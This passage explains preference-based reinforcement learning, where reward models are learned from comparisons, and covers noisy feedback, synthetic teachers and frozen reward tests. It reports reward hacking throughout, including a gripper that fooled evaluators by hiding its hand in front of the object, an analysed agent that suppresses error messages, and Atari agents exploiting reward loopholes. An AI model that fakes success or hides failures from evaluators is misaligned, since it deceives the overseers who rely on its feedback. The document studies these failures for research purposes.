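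However, the bound covers only how well the agent can evaluate what it is already doing, and to improve, the agent must also judge actions it does not yet take. If the reward model overrates one of those actions, ε stays small until the agent tries it, and then only new answers can correct the mistake, as in Pong. In some of the harder tasks, Hu and colleagues' agents at first learned faster than SAC with the true reward, but they stopped improving once the answers ended.

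### Keeping the agent away from overrated actions

*STAR* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) addresses that gap with two restraints. One stops the usual loss from pushing the preferred clip's lead ever higher, by training the reward model to predict each answer with a probability somewhat below 100%. If the target is 95%, the loss is lowest at a lead of ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.9 points. Raising the lead to 5 increases the loss from 0.20 to 0.26. Christiano and colleagues' allowance for random answers does not have this effect, because their loss keeps falling as the lead grows.

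The other restraint applies to the policy. An off-policy learner values an action by its immediate reward plus the estimated value of what can follow. Because it selects the action with the highest estimate, it tends to choose actions whose value it has overestimated, often ones it has hardly tried. STAR trains a second, more conservative estimate using only actions in memory, and penalises the policy for departing from behaviour that scores well under that estimate.

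On three locomotion and three arm tasks, with 100 to 4,000 synthetic answers per task, STAR averaged 94% of the performance of SAC trained on the true reward, compared with 70% for MRN, 53% for PEBBLE and 43% for SURF. Bai and colleagues did not compare STAR with Hu and colleagues' method here. They also tested STAR offline, using recorded trajectories and answers from real people. On four maze tasks, it averaged 58.7 against 55.9 for the best earlier preference method, a much smaller lead than in the first tests.

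### Are comparisons harder to learn from than rewards?

Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) proved in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* that, for a wide range of preference models, algorithms designed for ordinary rewards can learn from preferences with little or no extra experience, even though a comparison contains less information than a numerical reward.

If the teacher's answers follow a formula such as Bradley–Terry, learning from comparisons reduces to learning from rewards that contain small errors. Suppose a teacher compares a new trajectory with a fixed one 100 times and prefers the new one 73 times. The new trajectory's reward is then higher by about ln(73/27), or 1.0 points, with a standard error of about 0.2. An algorithm that tolerates errors of this size can treat this estimate as a reward. This method, like recovering the scale of a reward, works only if the teacher sometimes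 prefers the worse trajectory.

Wang and colleagues also cover preferences that no reward can express. Someone may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so no trajectory is best. The goal is then to find a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Such a policy may have to choose at random among several kinds of behaviour. Finding it means solving a game in which each player tries to produce the behaviour that the teacher prefers.

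*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers agents that receive only one reward per trajectory, and proves that learning from comparisons has the same guarantee as learning from these rewards. *Exploration-Driven Policy Optimization in RLHF* (2024) analyses policy gradient methods and gives a theoretical explanation of why a small amount of human feedback can be enough.

These results show that comparisons are not inherently a poor source of information. They describe how the required data grows with the problem's difficulty, so they do not imply that 100 answers will teach a robot to walk. They also assume that the teacher's answers follow the stated model.

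### What the savings measure

The papers report needing six, ten and twenty times fewer comparisons than earlier work, but these factors can't be multiplied together. Each method does well in the paper that introduced it, and the ranking of the others varies between papers.

| Experiment | PEBBLE | SURF | RUNE | Newly proposed method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REED: five tasks, two budgets each | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
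| Bai and colleagues: six tasks | 0.53 | 0.43 | not tested | 0.94 |
| Hu and colleagues: unlocking a door, 2,000 comparisons | 74% | 51% | not tested | 80% |

The first two rows give performance relative to SAC with the true reward, and the third gives success rates. SURF performs better than PEBBLE in one row and worse in the other two. RUNE's advantage disappears in the REED experiments.

The number of comparisons is also a poor measure of how much the teacher has to watch. Lee and colleagues used 10-step clips on the arm tasks, so PEBBLE's 2,500 comparisons for the window task, with two clips each, covered 50,000 steps. The settings Hu and colleagues list for SURF include 60-step clips, and at that length its 400 comparisons would cover 48,000 steps. SURF beat PEBBLE when both had 400 comparisons, but much of its sixfold saving over the published figure may come from longer clips. Hejna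 and Sadigh also found that PEBBLE improved when they lengthened its clips to 25 steps and updated its reward more often. Their twentyfold saving is based on how many comparisons each method was given, and PEBBLE did not always need all of its comparisons. In Liang and colleagues' experiments, it learned to close a door in every run with 1,000 comparisons, five times the 200 that Hejna and Sadigh used.

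Almost all the figures come from synthetic teachers. Park and colleagues acknowledge that human teachers would be ideal but say that using them makes it hard to evaluate algorithms quickly and quantitatively. Lee and colleagues built B-Pref around simulated teachers for the same reason, though they included some that make mistakes. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) still uses 2,000 pairs judged by a program for some tasks, but it uses 100 pairs judged by people for one task with a robot hand.

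A program can also rank the near-identical clips that selection by disagreement tends to produce, which Hejna and Sadigh found people often could not do. They let the user skip questions and, in the arm tasks, picked half the questions at random. The number of comparisons that is enough when a program answers may therefore be too small for a person, even one who makes no mistakes, because a person cannot tell which clip is better in some pairs.

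A synthetic teacher also passes on any fault in the benchmark's reward. In a running task, that reward depends only on forward speed, and Hu and colleagues found that the synthetic teacher preferred a robot sliding forward on its back to one standing still. Agents trained on its answers ran aggressively and sometimes rolled over, while agents trained on 100 answers from the researchers ran more naturally. An agent that learned what people want could thus get a lower score than one that learned the benchmark's reward, as with the robot that earned the maximum on one leg. Like the APRIL experiments, these tests measure how quickly a method recovers a goal somebody has already written down, including its faults.

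Finally, the scores measure the performance of the policy that was trained alongside the reward model. The reward model only has to guide that policy towards better behaviour at each stage of training. Hu and colleagues' method takes advantage of this by making the reward model most accurate on what the current policy does. Such a model could be badly wrong about behaviour that a different policy would try, so other researchers have tested finished reward models by training new policies on them.

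Unusually, Liang and colleagues measured the reward model directly. They used the EPIC distance, which ignores differences between rewards that cannot affect the best policy, and found RUNE's rewards closer to the true ones than PEBBLE's. But they compared the rewards on steps taken by a random policy. A reward model can be accurate on those steps and still assign too high a reward to something that only a capable agent would find.

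## The gripper that only appeared to grasp: errors in the human's answers

New answers can correct a reward model in Pong because the teacher sees who wins each point. In its 2017 announcement, OpenAI described a task in which a simulated robot had to grasp an object, but the evaluators could not see whether it had. The robot learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, and the evaluators mistook this for a grasp. The researchers solved this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the picture, which made depth easy to judge.

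People's answers were wrong here, but the reward model may have worked perfectly. It is trained to predict those answers, and if people prefer clips with the hand in front of the object, a model that gives those clips a high reward predicts correctly. Testing it on answers held back from training would not reveal the problem, because people would have made the same mistake in those. The training algorithm also succeeded, since it found behaviour that the model rates highly.

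### Rewarding what looks good

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed this situation mathematically. In their model, the evaluator sees only part of what happens and forms a belief about the rest. The evaluator then compares trajectories by the total reward they expect under that belief, with Bradley–Terry errors. If the same events always look the same to the evaluator, a reward model fitted to unlimited answers gives each trajectory, up to a constant,

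learned return = Σ (evaluator's probability for an explanation × true return under that explanation)

where the sum covers every explanation that fits what the evaluator saw.

Suppose a real grasp is worth 10 points and anything else is worth 0. On the screen, a hand in front of the object looks exactly like a real grasp, and an evaluator who sees either one is 80% sure that the grasp is real. The real grasp and the apparent one then both get a learned return of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. Suppose also that the robot's attempts at a real grasp succeed 60% of the time and otherwise visibly fail.

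| Behaviour | True average return | Learned average return |
|---|---|---|
| Try to grasp the object | 6 | 4.8 |
| Hold the hand in front of it | 0 | 8 |

An agent trained on the learned return stops grasping and fakes it instead. A more suspicious evaluator would not change this. If the evaluator is only 30% confident that an apparent grasp is real, the learned returns fall to 1.8 for the real grasp and 3 for the fake one, so the agent still does better by faking. The depth lines help because they let the evaluator tell the two apart and give 10 points to the real grasp and none to the fake.

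The evaluator's confidence in this example stays at 80% even after the robot starts faking every grasp. An ideal reasoner who knew the robot's exact policy would, as Lang and colleagues point out, give correct feedback without seeing anything, but people who judge short clips don't know the policy.

Suspicion does help in one of the paper's examples, where a software agent can suppress the error messages from a failed installation. A log without messages could also mean that the agent never tried to install anything. Suppose a visible failure lowers the reward by 5 points, a hidden one lowers it by 10, and the installation succeeds often enough to be worth trying. The agent then learns to hide its errors unless a person who sees a log without messages thinks there is at least a 50% chance that a failure was hidden.

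An evaluator's suspicion can also cause problems. In another example, the agent produces a long log that the person does not want to read, just to prove that the installation worked. Lang and colleagues proved that, leaving ties aside, a policy that is best under the learned return but not under the true one differs from the truly best policy in at least one of these two ways. It makes the evaluator overestimate it more, or it gives up true return so that the evaluator underestimates it less, or both.

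A learner that knows what the evaluator believes can sometimes correct for the evaluator's errors. In four small simulated tests, the standard method never found the best behaviour, while a version that used the evaluator's beliefs found it in three, once by luck. It could not do so reliably for the gripper. From the answers, the learner can infer only that 0.8 times the value of a real grasp plus 0.2 times the value of a fake one equals 8. Values of 10 and 0 fit, but so do 0 and 40, which would make faking a grasp the goal. More answers from the same camera angle would not help the learner tell which pair is right.

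### Hitting the ball and staying alive

Evaluators can see everything relevant and still teach the wrong reward. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained agents on nine games and compared contractors' answers with those of a synthetic teacher that judged by the game score. The contractors' answers led to higher scores only in BeamRider, with similar scores in most games and clearly lower ones in Pong, Breakout and Montezuma's Revenge.

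Some of the gap came from mistakes in 5% to 10% of the contractors' answers. To measure their effect, the researchers made the synthetic teacher give wrong answers at various rates. Errors at the contractors' rate made little difference in most games but significantly hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge, an exploration game in which points are rare.

The contractors also taught a different reward from the game's. In Pong and Breakout, they prioritised hitting the ball over scoring points. The agent could then sometimes benefit from dropping the ball, because the restart gave it an easy one to hit. In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked down clips in which the character died, although the game does not subtract points for this, and the agent became passive. They also favoured clips where the agent seemed to explore in particular directions. This created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward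 pits", where the agent repeated the same fruitless behaviour instead of exploring.

Unlike the gripper's evaluators, these contractors did not misread the clips. Hitting the ball and staying alive usually help a player score, but as rewards they have the same defect as the targets in CoastRunners. Comparisons were supposed to spare people from specifying such stand-ins for the real goal. But each clip lasted about 1.7 seconds, and when nobody scores in that time, a person who wants to give an answer has to judge by something else.

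Differences between the human answers and the game score do not always matter. In Qbert, the contractors' answers did not capture whether the agent had covered one tile or two in a short clip, yet the learned reward followed the score well over 1,000 steps. There is also less evidence on people than on the synthetic teacher, because there was only one run with human answers, while the other conditions had several runs.

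### A good decision or a good result

The contractors had instructions to judge only the outcome visible in the clip. People may find this unnatural. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people judge a clip partly by how good its decisions were, whereas the usual formula considers only the sum of its rewards. They measure the quality of decisions by regret, the amount of reward that a clip's actions threw away. When actions have predictable results,

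regret = V(start) − (sum of rewards in the clip + V(end))

where V is the highest total reward the agent can still earn from a given situation.

Suppose a delivery van is five steps from its destination and every step costs 1 point. One clip shows it driving two steps towards the destination, and another shows it driving two steps away. Both have a summed reward of −2, so the usual formula predicts that people will choose each clip half the time. The van's best possible future is −3 at the end of the first clip and −7 at the end of the second. Their regrets are therefore

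- towards the destination: −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0
- away from the destination: −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4

If the Bradley–Terry model uses the difference in regret instead of the difference in reward, it predicts that people choose the van that drives towards its destination 98% of the time.

The sum of rewards can also favour the wrong clip. Knox and colleagues describe one clip in which a car speeds towards a brick wall and another in which a car escapes a crash with a scrape. The first has the higher sum because it ends before the car hits the wall.

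If people judge by regret but the reward model adds up rewards, the model wrongly learns the quality of a decision as its reward. In the van example, it would learn a reward of 0 for a step towards the destination and −2 for a step away, or the same numbers plus a constant. In Pong, a well-played return can be as good a decision as a winning shot, so the model would reward the agent for every return. This may partly explain why agents trained on the contractors' answers learned to hit the ball, though Ibarz and colleagues did not test it.

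To find out how people choose, Knox and colleagues recruited crowd workers to judge clips of a delivery van on a grid of 100 squares. Reaching the destination earned 50 points, hitting a sheep lost 50, and driving carried small penalties. The workers first learned the rules by playing, with the points expressed as dollars. After removing those who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 answers from 50 people.

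Each formula's score was its loss on answers it had not been fitted to. Guessing 50/50 every time gives a loss of 0.69. The summed reward had a loss of 0.62 and regret 0.57, meaning they typically gave the actual answer a probability of about 54% and 57%. Regret predicted people's answers better, but neither formula predicted them well. Some of the loss was unavoidable because people could also answer "same", and each such answer has a loss of at least 0.69 under either formula.

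Learning with regret also produced a nearly optimal policy more often when there were few answers, between about 18 and 90. With 180 or more, both formulas always produced one, though regret usually did slightly better. The comparison favored the summed reward, because the researchers had collected a second set of answers to help it. Without that set, the summed reward led to policies worse than choosing actions at random.

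The regret model has a weakness too, because it assumes that people can recognise good decisions. The workers had practised on a small map, but somebody watching an unfamiliar robot may not know the best action. Regret is also harder to compute, since V depends on the reward being learned.

### Simulated teachers with human faults

Lee and colleagues built typical human faults into the simulated teachers of B-Pref. One teacher gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. Another errs with the probability given by the Bradley–Terry formula. A short-sighted teacher gives each step 0.9 times the weight of the step after it, so a step 22 steps before the end of a clip counts about a tenth as much as the last one. Another teacher skips the question when neither clip shows much of the desired behaviour, and another calls two clips equal when their rewards are similar.

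Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE and an updated version of the 2017 method on two walking robots and two robot-arm tasks. Both methods often did badly with the two teachers that gave wrong answers. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that PEBBLE's performance drops by 20% when a tenth of the answers are wrong. Skipped questions and ties did not cause this kind of harm. On the four-legged robot, they even gave better results than a perfect teacher who always chose, perhaps because a forced choice between two nearly equal clips makes the reward model learn a distinction that hardly matters.

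An interface should therefore let people decline to answer. But B-Pref varies only one fault at a time, and all its teachers judge by the benchmark's reward, so none of them mistakes a fake grasp for a real one or prefers hitting the ball to scoring.

### Random errors and shared errors

If 25 people answer the same question and each has a 30% chance of pressing the wrong key, the majority is wrong less than 2% of the time. If a misleading camera angle instead gives each person a 70% chance of choosing the worse clip, the majority is wrong more than 98% of the time. Extra answers increase the confidence of the learner's estimate in both cases, but in the second case that estimate favors the worse clip.

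A reward model usually gets only one answer for each pair of clips, but answers about similar pairs serve the same purpose as repeated questions. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) tested this with 300,000 comparisons, of which Bradley–Terry noise had reversed 33.6%. The results still showed the trend that the paper's theory predicts for clean answers, though slightly less clearly. For noisy answers, the theory predicts the same trend only with more comparisons. Random errors therefore increase the number of comparisons needed but don't change what the model eventually learns.

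Wrong answers are especially harmful to methods that rely on few answers. Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*, compared several of these methods on six tasks with five rates of random error. Averaged over those rates, PEBBLE scored 692 out of about 1,000 with the Walker robot, and SURF scored 211. SURF's pseudo-labels can spread a mistake learned from one wrong answer to many other clips.

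### Filtering out suspect answers

RIME tries to identify the wrong answers. Neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions, so an answer that strongly contradicts the model's current prediction is more likely to be a mistake. If the model gave an answer a probability below 0.1%, RIME reverses it before training on it. RIME ignores answers whose surprise is lower but still above a second, moving threshold, and trains on the rest as usual. The moving threshold is more lenient early in training, when new behaviour can make correct answers look surprising too.

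The filter needs a reasonable reward model from the start, so RIME trains the reward model to predict the exploration reward during PEBBLE's exploration phase, instead of leaving it random until the first answers arrive.

With 30% of answers reversed at random, RIME pressed a button successfully in 80% of attempts and PEBBLE in 22%. At hammering a nail, the success rates were 59% and 9%. But RIME still needs more answers as the error rate rises:

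| Task and number of answers | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | 30% wrong | 30% wrong, twice as many answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, 500 | 909 | 806 | 493 | 741 |
| Four-legged robot, 2,000 | 484 | 400 | 117 | 301 |
| Pressing a button, 10,000 | 99.9% | 92% | 39% | 80% |

Doubling the number of answers recovers much of the loss, as one would expect if the errors are random.

Hypothesis space batch cutting, a method from Xie and colleagues, tolerates wrong answers without identifying which ones are wrong. It maintains a set of candidate reward models and removes those that contradict the person's answers. If candidates had to match every answer, a single mistake would permanently eliminate the true reward. The method therefore collects answers in batches, usually of ten, and counts how many each candidate matches. If it allows for 20% errors, it keeps the candidates that match at least eight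 of the ten.

They compared this with PEBBLE's way of learning a reward. A planning program then chose the actions in both cases. The scores below are true rewards.

| Task and method | No errors | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole, PEBBLE's reward learning | 143 | 101 | 52 | 43 |
| Swinging up a pole, batch cutting | 138 | 137 | 131 | 111 |
| Walker, PEBBLE's reward learning | 444 | 421 | 402 | 277 |
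| Walker, batch cutting | 459 | 441 | 447 | 417 |

Planning with the true reward scored 149 and 473. The method is certain to keep the true reward only if no batch contains more errors than the method allows for. In these tests, Xie and colleagues set the allowance to the actual error rate, but nobody knows a real person's error rate in advance. Errors also aren't spread evenly across batches. If each answer independently has a 20% chance of being wrong, about a third of batches of ten contain more than two errors. A larger allowance is safer. On Walker with 20% errors, allowing for 30% made little difference, although Xie and colleagues expect that larger allowances generally require more questions.

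### When the unusual answer is right

Neither method solves the gripper problem. If most evaluators take the fake grasp for a real one, their answers are consistent and easy to predict. RIME would then ignore or even reverse the surprising answer from the one evaluator who notices the gap between hand and object. Batch cutting tolerates such errors better, since it keeps the true reward as long as each batch contains few pairs with fake grasps. But it also keeps a reward that favors both real and fake grasps, which matches the fooled evaluators' answers better than the true reward does.

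Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, simulated errors that depend on what the clips show, such as particular features of the behaviour or how similar the two clips are. A leading noise-resistant method performed significantly worse in some of these settings, and a method with no protection against errors outperformed it in most of the settings tested.

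Real people's errors probably include many of this kind. Cheng and colleagues asked five students with no knowledge of robotics to teach Hopper a backflip, and told them only the goal. Nearly 40% of their answers contradicted the hand-written backflip reward, yet RIME learned to do consecutive backflips from 100 answers, far outperforming PEBBLE. If each answer had independently had a 40% chance of being wrong, 100 answers would have carried less than 3 bits of information, enough to pick one of about seven candidate rewards. So the disagreements were probably concentrated in certain pairs, such as those that were hard to tell apart. Some may not have been errors, since OpenAI found that backflips learned from human answers were more elegant than those learned from a hand-written reward.

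*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* reports even more disagreement in two sets of human answers about a robot hand turning a pen, where 55% and 60% of the answers contradicted the built-in reward. The paper treats this as noise, but random answers would contradict the reward only half the time on average. With so few answers, chance could explain the excess, but people may also have judged the hand by a standard that the reward does not contain. If they did, keeping only the answers that agree with the reward would remove the information that comparisons are meant to provide.

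Correcting errors that evaluators share requires better evidence about what happened in the clip. Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few judgments based on a full view, which are harder to collect, with many easier ones based on a partial view. For the gripper, some evaluators could watch from a second camera. If their answers differed from the others', researchers would know that the usual view was misleading.

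## Atari and half-cheetah: training a new agent on a finished reward model

An agent trained alongside its reward model can score well even if the model is wrong about behaviour that this agent never tries. In a stricter test, researchers take the reward model from a successful run, freeze it so that it receives no further answers, and train a new agent on it. They then score the new agent on the true reward. If the model has captured the task, the new agent should do at least as well as the old one, because its reward is good from the first step.

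How much this matters depends on what the designers need. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, point out that a designer who needs only one working policy for one environment can keep the agent and discard the reward. But a designer may later want to train a different kind of network or use a more powerful algorithm, and then the reward has to work for training an agent other than the one it was learned alongside.

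### Nine games with demonstrations

Ibarz and colleagues applied the test to nine Atari games, six of which had appeared in the 2017 experiments. They added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye because these games are hard to explore, and an agent left to itself rarely finds a way to score.

"Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari" (2018) keeps the 2017 reward model, with one network instead of three, but changes how the agent learns. The agent starts by imitating an expert game tester, who played three to nine episodes of each game. These demonstrations stay in its memory permanently. Throughout training, it is penalized if it fails to rate the tester's action clearly above the alternatives in a situation from the demonstrations.

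Training lasts 50 million steps, in 500 rounds of 100,000. After each round, the method draws random pairs of 1.7-second clips from the agent's latest play, a teacher compares them, and the reward model trains on all the answers so far. The full schedule has 6,800 comparisons, 500 of them before the first round, and the clips cover less than 1% of the agent's experience. The researchers estimate 750 answers an hour, which makes about nine hours of work. Most runs used a synthetic teacher.

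The demonstrations mattered most in games where points are rare. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents without them made no progress, however many comparisons they got. A teacher can't favor picking up a key if no clip shows the agent near one. In Qbert, agents with demonstrations and about 1,100 comparisons did better than agents with 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations. Even a fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single episode, helped significantly. Overall, demonstrations roughly halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance.

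The tester's demonstrations did harm in Enduro, where the tester averaged 641 points and agents trained on comparisons alone reached about 1,600. Adding comparisons improved on imitation alone in every game except Private Eye. In that game it made the agent much worse, unless the researchers also generated comparisons automatically by pairing each early clip of the agent with a clip of the tester and recording the tester's as better.

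### The score collapses

Ibarz and colleagues froze the reward model from the best run of each game and trained a new agent on it. The new agent did not do significantly better than the original agents in any of the nine games, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. As training went on, the predicted reward rose dramatically while the game score collapsed.

This failure is more serious than the endless rallies in Pong, where the frozen model had been trained only on answers from early in training. Here the model had been trained on answers from throughout a successful run, and a good agent had already trained on it.

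The three failures were the three games the researchers had added because they are hard to explore. When points are rare, the agent scores in neither clip of most pairs. The synthetic teacher rates such clips as equal, so few of its answers help the model learn what earns points. There was no comparable collapse in the other six games, so a reward model can pass this test.

The reward models had looked reasonable before new agents were trained on them. Ibarz and colleagues plotted predicted reward against game score for the original trained agents, and with a synthetic teacher the two agreed reasonably well in most games, especially over stretches of 1,000 steps. But those plots cover only agents that already played well. Like the correlations that Pan and colleagues computed for hand-written rewards, they are little evidence of what happens when a new agent searches for the highest reward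 it can find.

### Rewards at the wrong moment and of the wrong size

Ibarz and colleagues attribute the loopholes partly to timing. The predicted reward fits the score better over long stretches than over single clips, so the model often predicts roughly, but not exactly, when a point should be awarded.

Suppose that picking up a key earns 100 points, but the reward model assigns 20 points to each of the four steps before the pickup and 20 to the pickup itself. Any clip that contains all five steps gets the correct sum of 100. An agent can exploit the error by walking four steps towards the key, backing away and starting again, much like the boat circling the lagoon in CoastRunners. If each cycle takes eight steps and the model assigns 0 points to backing away, the agent collects 80 predicted points per cycle, or 10,000 in 1,000 steps, without picking up the key.

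Comparisons of ordinary play rarely expose such an error. A 25-step clip can overlap those five steps in 29 ways. It contains all five in 21 of them, and the pickup and part of the approach in another four. Only the remaining four end just before the pickup, so the model predicts points where there are none.

The other problem is that the comparisons reveal little about how much larger one reward is than another. The teacher gives the same answer whether a clip worth 10 points is compared with one worth 11 or one worth 100. To learn that 100 is more than 11, the model needs a comparison that links the two, and even then it learns only the order. To learn whether one event worth 100 outweighs five events worth 11, it would need a clip that contains all five smaller events, and 1.7 seconds is seldom long enough. Noisy answers would reveal the size of the gap, but the synthetic teacher makes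 no errors.

In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine, shoots enemies and collects divers. Bringing a full load of divers to the surface earns far more points than shooting, but the comparisons didn't capture how much more, and none of the agents learned to surface. The researchers had again replaced the end of each game with a small penalty, so an agent that stayed under water lost less from the penalty than it gained from the extra shooting time. An agent trained with learned rewards and demonstrations scored about 500, while the same algorithm reached 12,400 when it trained on the game's own score at every step.

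Seaquest went wrong in the original runs even though the teacher answered questions throughout. More answers of the same kind would probably not have helped much, because comparisons of short clips rarely provide the information that was missing.

### Better runners, worse rewards

McKinney and colleagues devoted a paper to the frozen test, which Ibarz and colleagues had covered in half a page, and asked what makes a learned reward fail it. Their main experiment used half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The true reward is forward speed minus a penalty for forceful movement, and a synthetic teacher answered the comparisons with Bradley–Terry noise. Their method resembled PEBBLE without the exploration phase.

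Each run used 2,000 comparisons of 50-step clips, spread evenly over 50 rounds. The researchers varied only how long the agent trained between rounds, so total training ranged from 1 million to 8 million steps per run. For each setting, they learned ten reward models and trained five new agents on each, or 50 retraining runs.

With more training between rounds, the original agents did better, but new agents trained on the finished reward model did worse. Anyone who compared settings only by the original agent's score would have chosen the one with the least reusable reward.

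McKinney and colleagues suspect that the comparisons had become too one-sided. For example, an agent might need 800,000 steps to learn to run. With 8 million steps in total, it trains for 160,000 steps between rounds of comparisons and runs well by the fifth round, so only about 200 of the 2,000 comparisons show it stumbling. With 1 million steps in total, it reaches the same level in the fortieth round, after about 1,600 comparisons. The researchers' plots show a similar pattern, with clips from the long runs clustered at high true reward and clips from the short runs spread across the whole range.

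A reward model from a long run may therefore distinguish a good stride from a slightly better one and still give little guidance on getting from stumbling to running. The original agent no longer needs that guidance, but a new agent starts out stumbling and may get stuck there. That would be a different failure from the one in Atari, where the new agents found behavior that the reward model scored too highly.

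This explanation is a hypothesis, and McKinney and colleagues did not test it by putting clips of bad running back into the comparisons. An experiment in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) gives it some support. The reward model for half-cheetah learned only from random exploration and was then frozen. Agents trained this way matched agents trained on the true reward in half-cheetah and in four of the six other tasks. The model learned from numerical rewards instead of comparisons, but clumsy behaviour evidently contained enough information to recover a reward as simple as half-cheetah's. In a grid task called Absent Supervisor, the exploration data did not reveal the true reward, and the agent hacked the frozen model.

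If the hypothesis is right, there is a trade-off between using fewer comparisons and learning a reusable reward. Hu and colleagues' method, which collects comparisons only on the agent's most recent behaviour, would make the clips even more one-sided.

### Two rooms and five networks

McKinney and colleagues found a clearer case of spurious reward in a 20-by-20 grid world, divided into an inside and an outside half by a wall with a narrow gap. The agent earns reward for staying inside. The original agents soon did so, and from then on the comparisons contained few clips from the outside half. The reward model's predictions there went uncorrected, and a single network predicted more reward on some outside squares than anywhere inside.

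The original agents did well regardless. But when the researchers computed the best policy for the finished reward, some of the new policies were substantially better than the original agents, and almost as many were substantially worse, with a return close to zero. With an ensemble of five networks, every new policy did at least as well as the original agent. The ensemble hardly changed the original agents' performance, so the usual evaluation would have shown no benefit from it.

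Averaging helps because the networks predict different rewards for the same unvisited square. Suppose the inside squares have a reward of 10, and one network's predictions for the 200 outside squares scatter around 0 with a standard deviation of 4. The highest of these predictions will typically be about 11, so the best policy for this reward goes outside. If the errors of five networks are independent, the standard deviation of their average is 4/√5, or about 1.8. The highest average prediction is then typically about 5, so the agent stays inside.

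This works only for errors that the networks do not share. If all the networks learn from clips that rarely end just before the pickup, they may all reward the approach to the key. The 2017 method already averaged three networks, and its agents still fell into endless rallies when the answers stopped early. According to a survey of earlier results in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), ensembles can substantially reduce the exploitation of learned rewards in language models but do not eliminate it, because all members share some faults.

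McKinney and colleagues did not report a test of ensembles on half-cheetah. In another grid world, of 10 by 10 squares, longer training did not hurt the retrained policies, even though the EPIC distance between the learned and the true reward grew after 400,000 steps. A direct measurement of a reward model can therefore get worse without affecting the agents trained on it.

### Searching harder against a fixed reward

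A frozen reward can also fail when nobody trains a new agent on it. Some robots plan with a reward model. At each step they generate many possible sequences of actions, score them, and carry out the start of the best ones. Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, measured what happens as this search becomes more intensive.

Their planner starts from a policy that copies recorded behaviour. It adds random noise to that policy's plan to produce 256 variants, each 20 steps long, and runs them in an exact simulator, so any error in the scores comes from the reward model. It then averages the variants, giving more weight to those with high predicted reward. A gentle search spreads the weight over many variants, while a hard search gives nearly all of it to the top few. The table shows the true reward the robots earned.

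| Task and comparisons | Gentle search | Hard search |
|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, 2,000 from crowd workers | 480 | 262 |
| Hopper, 2,000 from crowd workers | 468 | 356 |
| Opening a drawer, 500 synthetic | 707 | 504 |
| Opening a drawer, 2,000 synthetic | 899 | 948 |
| Sliding a plate, 500 synthetic | 950 | 436 |
| Sliding a plate, 2,000 synthetic | 977 | 319 |

With the true reward, searching harder raised half-cheetah's result from 884 to 980. Hopper is weaker evidence because hard search did worse there even with the true reward. Quadrupling the number of comparisons made hard search safe for the drawer task but not for the plate task.

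The drawer task also shows that the reward model's accuracy is a poor guide to whether a search using it will succeed. One of the researchers compared 300 pairs of clips without knowing their true rewards, and 97.6% of the choices agreed with the true ranking. With the resulting model, the least intensive search opened the drawer in all 20 runs, but every search above a certain intensity left it shut in all 20.

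Bakshi and Bose explain this with a bound. If the planner divides its weight equally among the k best of N plans, then

true gain ≥ predicted gain − σ × √(N/k − 1)

where the gain is the improvement over an average plan, and σ is the standard deviation of the reward model's errors across the plans. Suppose the predicted scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point, and σ is 0.2.

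| Plans used | Predicted gain | Possible loss from errors | Guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best 16 of 256 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Best 1 of 256 | 2.8 | 3.2 | −0.4 |

The harder search finds a plan with a higher predicted reward but a lower guaranteed reward. The bound describes the worst case, in which the errors favour exactly the plan that the planner picks, but picking the highest prediction tends to select plans with large errors. The relevant σ is the one for the planner's own plans, which are variants of a single movement, and accuracy on a broad set of recorded clips does not measure it.

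The safest remedy tested estimates σ from 100 ranked pairs of the planner's own plans and limits the search accordingly. On the drawer and plate tasks, it earned 86% to 94% of the reward that the copied policy earns without any search, so it prevented disasters but lost the benefit of planning. Ensembles helped in some tasks and hurt in others. Collecting comparisons of the planner's own trajectories and training the reward model on them helped most.

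### Keeping a person in the loop

That last result agrees with what Ibarz and colleagues say about their own frozen test. They never recommended freezing the model, because a teacher who keeps answering can mark down an exploit once it shows up in the clips, as with the rallies in Pong. They found persistent reward hacking only with frozen models. When the teacher kept answering, the game score sometimes dropped temporarily as the predicted reward rose, especially when some of the answers were wrong.

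This is good evidence for Atari, though mostly with a synthetic teacher, which never misses an exploit. It also doesn't cover the reward pits that the contractors created by rewarding the wrong thing.

Continued feedback is more demanding than its nine hours suggest, because someone has to be available throughout training. Under the researchers' schedule, the teacher gives roughly 50 answers per 100,000 steps at the start and about 5 at the end, so a late exploit has to be common before it shows up in many clips. The contractors answered about every six hours, and the agent took around 1.2 million steps in between. Exploiting a game for that long does no harm, but a physical robot might cause some, since people can object to its misbehavior only after it happens.

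More importantly, continued feedback had not repaired the reward models themselves. The models that failed in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye came from runs with continued feedback, and they still had loopholes at the end of training. The feedback had steered the first agent past these errors, which is enough for a good policy. Each answer corrects the model for the agent's current behavior. Once the agent has found a good way to play, it tends to keep playing that way, and the clips stop showing other behavior. A new agent explores in a different order and can reach a loophole that the first one never came near.

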